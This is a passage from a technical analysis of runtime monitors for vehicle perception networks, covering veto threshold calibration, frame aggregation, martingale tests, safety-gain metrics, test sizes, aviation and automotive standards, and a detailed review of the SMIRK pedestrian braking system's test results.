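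### Choose both thresholds together

The primary model has its own threshold, the confidence at which it reports a pedestrian. If designers lower it, the model misses fewer people but raises more false alarms, some of which the veto can then remove. Suppose they allow the whole system to miss 3 per cent of people. The first veto formula then gives the largest *r*ₕ the monitor can have at each setting of the model's threshold.

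| Model's threshold | Model misses (*m*) | Model's false alarms (*a*) | Largest *r*ₕ allowed | *r*ₙ at that setting | System's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.51% | 40% | 0.48% |
| Medium | 2% | 1% | 1.02% | 70% | 0.30% |
| Low | 1% | 3% | 2.02% | 85% | 0.45% |

All three systems miss the same share of people, but the one with the medium setting raises the fewest false alarms. A team might never find that setting if it tuned the camera network first and then handed it to another team for monitoring.

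Developers have to collect new calibration scores for each setting of the model, because the extra people it reports at a lower threshold are the faint or half-hidden ones, whose OOD scores may well be higher. Trying many pairs of thresholds on the same images and keeping the best also invalidates the guarantee, since that pair may have done well by chance. A simple safeguard is to choose the model's threshold on one set of images and calibrate the monitor's on another.

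*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) takes a stricter approach for robots that follow written instructions. It tests each candidate threshold against two limits, one on successful runs with an alarm and one on failed runs without a timely alarm. If no threshold passes both tests, the method selects none. An equivalent rule for a veto would require an *r*ₕ of at most 1 per cent and an *r*ₙ of at least, say, 50 per cent. If no threshold meets both conditions, the monitor should not be able to cancel alarms.

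A monitor with two scores presents a similar choice. Römer and colleagues combined a score for unfamiliar camera images with one for uncertainty about the robot's next movements. With one type of threshold, requiring both scores to be high caught 91 per cent of failed runs and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of successful ones. Requiring only one caught every failure but wrongly flagged 95 per cent of the successes. A veto should normally require both, since that can only lower *r*ₕ, though it also lowers *r*ₙ.

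### From single frames to whole encounters

A car sees a pedestrian in many frames, so the designers also need a rule for combining flags. Suppose that the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of frames that show a correctly reported person, that these errors are independent, and that each encounter lasts 20 frames. If a single flag cancels the braking for good, as under SMIRK's rule of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", the chance of losing the person is:

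1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 per cent

If cancelling instead requires flags in three of five consecutive frames, the chance of cancelling is about one in 100,000 for any five consecutive frames and about one in 10,000 over all 20 frames.

Real errors are rarely independent across frames, because a costume is as odd in the tenth frame as in the first. If the monitor flags 1 per cent of people in every frame and the rest in none, both rules lose 1 per cent of people. In an intermediate case, it flags 0.5 per cent of people in every frame and everyone else in a random 0.5 per cent of frames.

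| Wrong flags, on about 1% of frames | One flag cancels for good | Three flags in five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% of people lost | 0.01% |
| Half persistent, half random | 10% | 0.5% |
| Fully persistent | 1% | 1% |

Voting therefore removes random errors but leaves persistent ones, which are the kind to expect from an out-of-distribution detector. It also affects the false alarms. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of the frames that show a traffic cone, and each frame is independent, at least three of five frames will be flagged 99 per cent of the time. If it flags 40 per cent, that falls to 32 per cent of the time.

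Frames from the same encounter are correlated, so developers cannot treat 999 frames from 20 encounters as 999 exchangeable cases when they calibrate the threshold. They can instead reduce each encounter to one number. Under the one-flag rule, that number is the highest score in the encounter. Under the three-of-five rule, developers take the third-highest score in every run of five frames and keep the largest of these values. They then apply the conformal formula with *n* as the number of encounters, not frames. On average, the veto will cancel at most the permitted share of real encounters, however strongly the frames within each one are correlated. Luo and colleagues similarly drew only one trajectory from each driving scene.

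Robot researchers now commonly calibrate this way. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* smooths the scores over 50 time steps and takes the maximum for each run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives a limit on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run, provided that conditions don't shift. Other papers let the threshold vary with time, because scores tend to change during a task. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this but leaves out the formula's small *n* + 1 correction, so it treats its error rate as approximate. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the natural counterpart is a threshold that varies with distance.

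Römer and colleagues also compared detectors that used different amounts of a run's history. Judging each time step alone flagged most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the run was more accurate but detected failures much later, and it recognised failed runs mainly because they lasted longer. Adding up scores over a sliding window of recent steps avoided most of the false flags, with only a slight delay in detection.

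### What waiting costs

Each extra frame takes time, during which the car keeps moving:

distance lost = speed × extra frames ÷ frame rate

A car moving at 20 metres per second, with a camera recording ten frames per second, travels 4 metres between the first frame and the third. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. If its camera first captures a pedestrian 25 metres ahead and the car waits for the third frame before braking, it will still be moving at 8 metres per second, about 29 kilometres an hour, when it reaches them. A monitor that misses its computing deadlines adds to the delay.

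A faster camera shortens the wait for extra frames but makes consecutive frames more alike. At 30 frames per second, the vehicle travels only 1.3 metres while the system waits for two more frames, but those frames may add little information to the first.

The effect of the delay depends on what the car does while it waits. If it holds off braking until the monitor has had three frames in which to flag the report, it has 4 metres less in which to stop for a real pedestrian. If it brakes at the first report and releases the brakes only after three flags, the wait doesn't delay braking for a correctly reported pedestrian. A false alarm then causes at most a fifth of a second of braking, which slows the car by up to 1.6 metres per second. In an alarm arrangement, the car can't brake first and confirm later because the flags trigger the braking, so every frame of confirmation leaves less distance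 in which to stop.

### Accumulating evidence with a martingale

Counting flags gives a score barely above the threshold the same weight as an extreme one. A *martingale test* instead uses the size of each score. The monitor first converts each score into a *p-value*, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. Familiar input produces p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while unfamiliar input produces many small ones.

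Prinster and colleagues explain the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that each p-value will be small. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.5 ÷ √*p*, which averages 1 when p-values are evenly spread, so the gambler can't expect to profit from familiar input. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, and a p-value of 0.64 reduces it to 62.5 per cent. If independent p-values keep coming from familiar input, the probability of ever reaching *c* units is at most 1/*c*. A monitor that flags at 100 units therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of flagging a familiar sequence, however long it lasts. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough for a flag, because 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. With p-values of 0.1, a flag takes 11 frames, and the car in the earlier example travels 20 metres between the first frame and the last.

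Frames from a moving car break the assumption of independence. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that the total would keep growing even on familiar input. They tried two ways round this. One monitor computed the martingale over only the last 5, 10 or 20 frames. The other used an autoencoder to generate several variations of each frame and tested those together. It then fed the results into a *CUSUM*, a running total that loses a fixed amount at every step and can't fall below zero, so that only sustained evidence builds up:

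*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log *M*ₜ₋₁ − *δ*)

Here *M* is the martingale for one frame and *δ* is the fixed amount. But the variations all come from one image, so ten small p-values are not ten separate pieces of evidence about the road.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors in a simulator, where a car had to brake for a stationary vehicle while rain increasingly affected its camera image. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 runs and exceeded it in 92. The monitors flagged all 92 and, depending on the settings, wrongly flagged zero to two of the 108. In one run, an unfamiliar speed-limit sign briefly produced small p-values, but the sliding window damped the effect. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 frames at 20 frames per second, or about 0.6 to 1 second. At 25 metres per second, the car's lowest starting speed, it travels 15 to 26 metres in that time. This delay may be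 acceptable when rain builds up gradually, but not when a child runs into the road.

More recent martingale tests suit even slower changes. The tests by Prinster and colleagues needed about 115 to 192 observations on average to detect a harmful change in how inputs relate to the correct answers, on three datasets unrelated to driving. At ten frames per second, 115 observations take 11.5 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 230 metres. These tests also need the correct answers, which on the road would come only from later labelling. A manufacturer could still run them on recorded encounters to detect when its calibration set no longer resembles the traffic its cars meet, in which case the 1 per cent cap on cancelled alarms may no longer hold.

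## Test the monitored system as a whole

Calibration can limit how often a veto cancels true alarms, but it doesn't show whether the car has become safer. Neither do the two figures that researchers usually publish for a detector, AUROC and the *false positive rate at 95 per cent recall*. The latter is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95 per cent of familiar ones, so a lower rate is better.

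An invented example shows how far these figures can mislead. Two monitors check a camera network's pedestrian reports. Real people are the familiar inputs, and other objects are the unfamiliar ones. Monitor A gives 90 per cent of the objects higher scores than any person, but its scores don't separate the other 10 per cent from people. Monitor B gives every object a higher score than 95 per cent of the people. The remaining 5 per cent of people, perhaps those in unusual clothes, score higher than every object.

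| | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall | False alarms removed if *r*ₕ may be at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 95% | 9.5% | 90% |
| Monitor B | 95% | 0% | 0% |

B looks at least as good as A on a benchmark, but it is useless as a veto with a 1 per cent cap because every score above its threshold belongs to a person. Neither published figure depends on which outputs the primary model got right or on how a flag affects the brakes.

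### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues designed their three measures to take both into account. In the simplest form, developers run the primary model and the monitor on *n* labelled images and count:

safety gain = (images with *f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*) and *m*(*x*) = 1) ÷ *n*

residual hazard = (images with *f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*) and *m*(*x*) = 0) ÷ *n*

availability cost = (images with *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) and *m*(*x*) = 1) ÷ *n*

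Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each a share of all the images, so safety gain and residual hazard add up to the primary model's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by that error rate gives the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects. Dividing the availability cost by the model's accuracy gives the share of correct outputs it rejects. The two shares would be equal for a monitor that rejected images at random.

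The conversion is worth doing even for published results. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors for a network that classified small photographs, some with altered lighting. The first monitor used the network's own activations and had an availability cost of 0.154, about half the 0.304 of the second, which used an autoencoder. But the first monitor rejected 23 per cent of the wrong outputs and 23 per cent of the correct ones, no better than random rejection. The second rejected 57 per cent of the wrong outputs and 45 per cent of the correct ones.

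These simple formulas assume that a rejection is always safe. The general form drops that assumption by scoring what happens to the system from the moment of the output to the end of the trip. Let *S* be the total safety score over that time and *M* the total score for progress on the task. Then, averaging over the situations the system will meet:

safety gain = average of [*S*(model with monitor) − *S*(model alone)]

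residual hazard = average of [*S*(perfect model) − *S*(model with monitor)]

availability cost = average of [*M*(model alone) − *M*(model with monitor)]

If a wrong rejection leads to a collision, *S* falls, and the safety gain can be negative. To show the difference, we can score each of the running example's 10,000 encounters with a person and 10,000 harmless ones. *S* is 0 if the car fails to act on a person and 1 otherwise, and *M* is 0 if it brakes needlessly and 1 otherwise.

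| How the same monitor is scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formulas | 0.0105 | 0.0045 | 0.0395 |
| General form, as a veto | −0.0147 | 0.0247 | −0.0045 |
| General form, as an alarm | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0248 |

Used as a veto, the monitor makes the car less safe and more available. By the simple formulas, it deals with 70 per cent of the primary model's errors and should make the car safer but less available.

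Nobody can compute *S* and *M* exactly for a real street, since that would require predicting everything that follows each output. Developers have to approximate them with labelled data or a simulator, and the approximations they choose can determine the outcome of the evaluation.

### Score the outcome as well as the output

Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drives along a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its camera network draws a box around a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. In this alarm arrangement, a monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast, as in fog, or if the boxes change implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with smoke, rain, sun flare, missing pixels and other disturbances, and scored the results in two ways.

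| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and stops over whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor does well when scored by frame, rejecting 76 per cent of wrong outputs and only 9 per cent of correct ones. But its effect on the whole system was mixed, since it prevented half the accidents and reduced availability by 80 per cent.

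Much of the gap arises because a single flag stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one wrong rejection meant losing every later frame. A monitor that independently flagged 9 per cent of correct frames would stop about 85 per cent of cars within 20 frames. Many of the frame errors would not have led to a collision, so catching them did not prevent one.

The outcome scores also have weaknesses. A real car could drive on after a needless stop, so 0.800 is probably too pessimistic. But the simulated car stopped instantly and the safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so needless braking could not lower that score. Accidents occurred in about eight of the 53 runs without the monitor, and preventing four of eight is compatible with a true prevention rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent.

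In the paper's drone example, a wrong rejection can be dangerous. When the drone loses track of its position, a network labels a low-resolution image of the ground and proposes landing sites free of roads and buildings. The monitor re-examines each site at full resolution and rejects it if it finds any road or building. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

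Guerin and colleagues first scored whether the monitor rejected unsafe sites, using 420 original and disturbed images. The safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195. They then scored the place where the drone would land, giving 0 to any site with a road or building in it and more to safer ground. The gain fell to 0.108, with a residual hazard of 0.212. The monitor therefore removed about a third of the hazard under the second scoring, compared with about four-fifths under the first. The first scoring does not penalize rejecting a good site, but doing so may leave the drone with nowhere better to go, and the researchers note that the gain can then be negative. They did not score availability, because the only purpose of an emergency landing is to keep people safe.

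### The runway experiment

In a study published in April 2026, Dario and colleagues used the simple formulas, which suit a landing aid if the aircraft has other instruments. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. By their strict standard, the detector was wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70 per cent of the total area the two covered. It was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

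| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model-error | 0.040 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| OOD and model-error | 0.071 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three single monitors have almost the same safety gain, but only the model-error monitor clearly did better than random rejection. The OOD monitor rejected roughly 91 of 447 wrong images and 332 of 1,765 correct ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ODD monitor's small lead over random rejection could also be due to chance. The images came from only 79 runways, and images of the same runway are very similar, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with the same number of independent images.

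Dario and colleagues found that the gain from combining monitors was close to the sum of the separate gains, which they regard as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because monitors that rejected images at random would also look complementary by this test, since each would reject images that the others had passed. If the three monitors rejected images independently of one another, at the rates in the table, they would together reject 51 per cent of the wrong images and 40 per cent of the correct ones. The observed figures are 48 and 39 per cent.

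The researchers then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The OOD monitor produced the following results at the highest level.

| Corruption | Detector wrong on | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 60.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 96% | 94% |
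| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 70% | 73% |

For noise, the safety gain was 0.816 and the residual hazard was zero, the best safety figures in the experiment. The monitor achieved them by rejecting every image, which has the same effect as turning the detector off. That may be the right response when the detector fails on four images in five. It is harder to justify in fog, where the detector was still right on 71 per cent of the images and the monitor let almost none of them through. With frosted blur, the monitor rejected images the detector got right slightly more often than images it got wrong.

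Within one kind of corruption, then, the OOD monitor had little or no ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It was useful because it separated corrupted images from clean ones, so its measured performance depends on how many of each the test contains. On an equal mixture of clean images and the noisiest ones, it would reject 84 per cent of the wrong outputs and 34 per cent of the correct ones. With one noisy image in 100, it would reject 23 per cent of the wrong outputs and 19 per cent of the correct ones. A developer who adds corrupted images to a test set to make it more demanding may therefore make the monitor look much better than it will be in service.

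The model-error monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors under the heaviest noise, and it rejected 46 per cent of the correct images. It examines the activations behind each box the detector draws, so it probably has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely and the detector draws no box.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems. They left a detailed analysis of the loss of availability outside the study's scope and describe it as a major open problem for all three kinds of monitor.

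### Count the errors that could cause harm

The simple formulas treat every error as equally dangerous, though a car can safely overlook someone sitting at a café. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tested the effect of counting only dangerous errors. It used recorded street images and several monitors that use conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to predict whether the object detector will err. The first comparison counted any missed object, and the second counted only misses of a stopped car in the vehicle's path.

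| Monitor | Dangerous misses flagged | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 23% | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 85% | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules (the new method) | 0% | 0.032 |

The neural network flagged most of the dangerous misses, but it also flagged about three-quarters of the other images. In the first comparison, it flagged only about 7 per cent of misses and 9 per cent of the other images. Changing which errors counted therefore moved it from one of the two least active kinds of monitor to the most active. None of the monitors did convincingly better than random flags on the dangerous misses.

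The paper concludes that its fuzzy-rule monitor can protect the car without reducing availability. The availability claim is true, but the safety gain was exactly zero. A monitor that never flagged anything would have matched it on safety and beaten it on availability. The test was also small, with roughly ten dangerous misses in about 2,300 images. Every monitor watched the same detector, so safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for each. The total instead varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

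A dangerous miss in one image does not by itself cause a crash. In the study's scenario, the car's tracking software drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a collision. The miss rate in the safety argument is 23 per cent. If misses in successive frames were independent, fewer than one 14-frame sequence in 500 million would consist entirely of misses. If a car missed in the first frame were also missed in every later one, 23 per cent of sequences would. The paper cautiously assumes that every miss causes a crash. Measuring the actual crash rate requires tests on whole encounters.

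### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to show that its veto cancels fewer than 0.1 per cent of true alarms. If the true rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong veto in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate still possible is therefore the solution of:

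(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent thus takes about 3,000 encounters with real people whom the primary model reports, without one wrong veto. The minimum of 299 calibration examples for a 1 per cent cap, in the previous section, comes from the same equation. (For 100 trials the formula gives 3 per cent. The 3.6 per cent mentioned earlier for 100 driving scenarios comes from a two-sided interval, which is a little wider.)

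One wrong veto raises the requirement to about 4,700 encounters, and two raise it to about 6,300. These figures hold only if the testers set the number of encounters in advance. Adding encounters after each failure until the result looks acceptable lowers the statistical confidence.

A good monitor may well fail such a test. If its true rate of wrong vetoes is 0.05 per cent, half the permitted level, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without one. At 0.01 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. The manufacturer therefore needs either a monitor whose rate is about a tenth of the permitted level or a much longer test.

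The 3,000 encounters also have to resemble those the car will meet. Twenty frames of one person count as one encounter, and 3,000 approaches to the same dummy on the same track reveal almost nothing about how the system handles children in costumes. A separate claim about people at night needs 3,000 encounters with people at night. In the Cadillac study described earlier, automatic braking acted about once in 10,000 miles, so collecting 3,000 activations would take some 30 million miles, even if all of them were for real hazards. A manufacturer could collect them by running the monitor in customers' cars without letting it affect the brakes, and recording which alarms it would have cancelled. That would measure *r*ₕ without putting anyone at risk, though someone would still have to establish which alarms were for real hazards.

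Supporting a claim about crashes takes far more testing. Suppose a car gets into a dangerous situation once in 10,000 kilometres, and its monitor resolves all but one in 1,000 of these situations. The car should crash once in 10 million kilometres, and proving that directly would take 30 million kilometres without a crash. Testing the car and the monitor separately takes much less driving, but only if the dangerous situations are simulated. The car's own rate would take about 30,000 kilometres to test, and the monitor would take 3,000 simulated situations. Waiting for the car to get into 3,000 dangerous situations on the road would take 30 million kilometres again. The simulated situations therefore have to match the kinds that this particular car gets into.

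### Test again after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues call the easier method "illusory", because retraining changes the kinds of dangerous situation that reach the monitor. They saved the driving network at five stages of training and ran each version on 2,400 trips in the simulation described earlier, in which a laser-based monitor could brake. The table compares the second and fifth versions on streets with twice the usual number of vehicles.

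| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre, network alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre, with monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Training made the network crash 26 per cent less often without the monitor but 18 per cent more often with it, because the monitor could handle a smaller share of the remaining dangers. The fifth version with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over four levels of traffic. A developer who combined the new network's crash rate with the monitor's old success rate would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

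The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even with its monitor, and the five versions came from a single training run, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in mature vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment only as proof that it can happen. The set-up also favoured the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a certain crash, so its false alarms couldn't cause accidents such as a collision from behind. False alarms were frequent, occurring in 0.4 to 1 per cent of time steps. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.6 per cent means a false alarm about every 17 seconds.

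They advise testing the network and monitor together after every change to the network. This is expensive for a company that retrains often, because it must collect the 3,000 encounters again each time. The company can reuse recorded images to see which alarms a new version of the network raises and which of them the monitor would cancel. Recordings are less useful for testing how the car behaves afterwards, since a car that brakes earlier would have seen different images from then on.

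The fuzzy-rule monitor can continue learning whenever developers retrain the object detector, but the new pair's error rate is then unmeasured. Even without retraining, the system may also need reassessment after events on the road. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* lists considering the implications for the safety case as one possible response to a flagged output.

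### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 26262 does not cover the errors of a perception model that works as designed. Two other ISO documents address them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations without any fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The central difficulty is deciding which safety metrics developers should measure and what numerical values would be acceptable. Bondavalli (2024) lists both as questions in slides on ISO/PAS 8800 from February 2024. Safety gain and residual hazard are candidate metrics, but someone still has to choose the limits.

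Rules for the operational design domain (ODD) are more concrete. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* follows ISO 34503, a standard for describing an ODD, and reports that the mode of description it uses requires a monitor to detect when the vehicle leaves the specified conditions. The study derived those conditions from the object detector's results. One rule excludes certain dark, low-contrast scenes on city streets on clear nights.

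Aviation guidance deals with unfamiliar input more directly. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, certification guidance requires monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training distribution. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD.

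The OOD monitor in the runway experiment carried out a simple version of the check against training data, and it was barely better than random rejection on ordinary images. Passing such a check therefore can't replace evidence that the monitored system is safer. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators seek broader evidence. They would ask applicants whether their tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how the results connect to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough as a fallback, and calls for a workable role with training, alerts and a means of recovery.

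Much of this framework is still provisional. EASA's published guidance, the second issue of its concept paper on AI, dates from March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026 the agency proposed a third issue that extends to advanced automation, where the responsible person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August. Advanced automation would include a landing system that overrode its own runway detector with no pilot aboard.

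EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

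## A monitor that cancels alarms: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

A Swedish group of companies and researchers built SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a driving simulator. Developers rarely publish enough about a monitored vehicle for an outsider to check whether the monitor helps, but SMIRK's developers did. In 2022, Borg and colleagues published its requirements, design, test results and safety case. A companion paper, *SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, 2022), presents the software and notes that the training data are also public. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

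SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is limited to very easy driving conditions. The road is a single rural lane through open fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. The car travels at no more than 70 kilometres an hour and meets at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line.

### From the radar to the brakes

A simulated radar tracks objects ahead, and SMIRK computes the time to collision from their relative speeds. SMIRK does nothing further until that time falls below four seconds. A car travelling at 70 kilometres an hour is then about 78 metres from a stationary object.

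SMIRK next passes the latest camera image to the primary model, a YOLOv5 detector trained only to find pedestrians. If the model finds none, the car continues driving. If it detects one with a confidence above 0.448, an autoencoder checks whether the detected person resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check whether the detection is physically plausible, for example by rejecting a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes, at full power, only if the detection passes both checks, so the checks can prevent braking but cannot trigger it on their own.

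The designers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but an odd object on the road altered too little of the image to stand out. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detector's box. The best was to stretch the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data. The autoencoder compresses this crop by about 97 per cent, to 1,024 numbers. Because the crop contains little besides the reported person, the monitor will react mainly to that person's appearance.

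### Which error the designers feared

At a workshop to analyse the hazards, the partners rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, with a high risk of death, but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe, though it can also be fatal, and very hard to control, because the driver would have no chance to counteract it. They concluded that the perception component had to guard against both.

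The case for a veto depends on that difference in controllability, and so on the driver paying attention. In the passenger-car study mentioned earlier, drivers often didn't brake at all, although some might have if the car hadn't acted first. Borg and colleagues describe the response to a rejected image as leaving control with the human driver, but SMIRK has no user interface, so the driver gets no signal that the system has just withheld braking.

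The monitor is required to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data", but the autoencoder can test only whether the input resembles that data.

### A threshold set on three people

The simulator's catalogue contained eight human figures and five grey geometric shapes. The developers trained the system on three of the human figures (a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business clothes) and some images of a cylinder, as an example of a non-person. They held back about a fifth of these images as validation data for choosing the thresholds.

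They set the autoencoder's threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.004, roughly the value at which the monitor rejected as many validation images as there were outliers in the set. This rule makes the two errors equal in number. If a set contains 50 cylinders and the monitor rejects 50 images, the number of cylinders it accepts equals the number of people it rejects. The rule doesn't weight either error or cap *r*ₕ, the share of true alarms cancelled.

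The choice of threshold also rests on very little evidence. Cylinders made up 0.23 per cent of the development data. If they were equally common among the 27,843 validation images, the threshold depended on about 64 pictures of one grey cylinder. The validation images showed only the three people the autoencoder had been trained to reconstruct, so the choice did not account for how the autoencoder would score anyone else.

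Plots of the reconstruction errors showed that the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up images in the training data. They compared using the monitor at all distances with using it only beyond 10, 20 or 30 metres. The separation was good beyond 30 metres, but a monitor used only at that range would be unavailable for much of an approach. They chose 10 metres as a compromise.

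So inside 10 metres, the car should brake for anything the detector classifies as a person. But the cut-off doesn't help a pedestrian whom the monitor rejected at 30 metres, because of the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". The designers justify this rule on the grounds that only one object appears at a time in the ODD.

### Two tests with opposite results

The developers generated 20 scenarios for each shape and 616 for each person, varying the person's speed, direction and distance. A stationary camera recorded ten images a second. Each person or shape appears in only one of the three datasets, so those in both tests were new to both networks. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the second test. The table counts images of objects within 80 metres.

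| | Internal test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| People | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker |
| Shapes | Sphere, cone | Cube, pyramid |
| False positives, detector alone | 444 | 330 |
| False positives, with monitor | 13 | 23 |
| Missed people, detector alone | 173 | 210 |
| Missed people, with monitor | 193 | 2,972 |
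| Share of true detections cancelled (*r*ₕ) | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| Share of false positives removed (*r*ₙ) | 97% | 93% |

In the internal test, the monitor removed 431 false positives and cancelled 20 correct detections, or about 22 false positives for each correct detection. In the verification test, it removed 307 false positives and cancelled 2,762 correct detections, or nine correct detections for each false positive. Both tests used the same threshold. *r*ₙ hardly changed between them, but *r*ₕ was about 90 times higher in the verification test.

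Some of these false positives were boxes around real people, for whom braking would be right. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 50 per cent, on the same measure as in the runway experiment, so a loose box around a real person counted as a false positive. They acknowledge this. Part of the monitor's score may therefore have come from rejecting detections of real people.

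Their breakdown of the results mostly removes that suspicion. Subtracting the false positives in images of people from the total leaves 306 caused by cubes and pyramids, and the monitor removed all 306. It also removed one loose box. The 23 false positives that remained were all loose boxes around people. (The paper attributes the 330 false positives to pyramids and children in roughly equal shares. That fits the 990 at all distances, of which children account for 512, but within 80 metres they account for only five.)

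The monitor also addressed a real weakness in the detector, which on its own reported a pedestrian in 456 of the verification set's 1,000 images from the scenarios with shapes. The detector's false-positive rate of 0.21 per cent looks low only because almost all the other images in the set show people.

### The construction worker

All 2,762 correct detections that the monitor cancelled in the verification test were of people within 50 metres. One of the paper's tables lists 2,972 misses for this range, the same as for 80 metres. But the detector's own 165 misses plus the 2,762 cancellations make 2,927, the figure Borg and colleagues use when they check their requirements.

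The losses were also uneven across the three people. Borg and colleagues report results for males, females and children. The verification set contains one of each, with almost the same number of images per group, so the "male" results must all come from the construction worker. The miss counts below cover all distances.

| Person | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with monitor | Detections cancelled | Share of detections within 50 m cancelled |
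|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 | 0.04% |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 | 0.7% |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 | about 9% |

The detector missed the construction worker least often, but the monitor cancelled about 200 times as many detections of him as of the woman. Most of the detector's misses of the child were at more than 80 metres, outside the ODD, where a child covers only a few pixels.

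The most likely reason is his clothing. The autoencoder had learned to rebuild casual and business clothes, and work clothes probably differ from these more than the woman's outfit or the child's jeans and sweatshirt do. Borg and colleagues don't discuss the cause. His sex is a poor explanation, because in the internal test the monitor cancelled ten detections of the man and eleven of the woman. Poor visibility doesn't explain it either, because only 61 of the 2,762 cancelled detections were of someone touching the edge of the image, and nearly all the rest were of people fully inside the frame.

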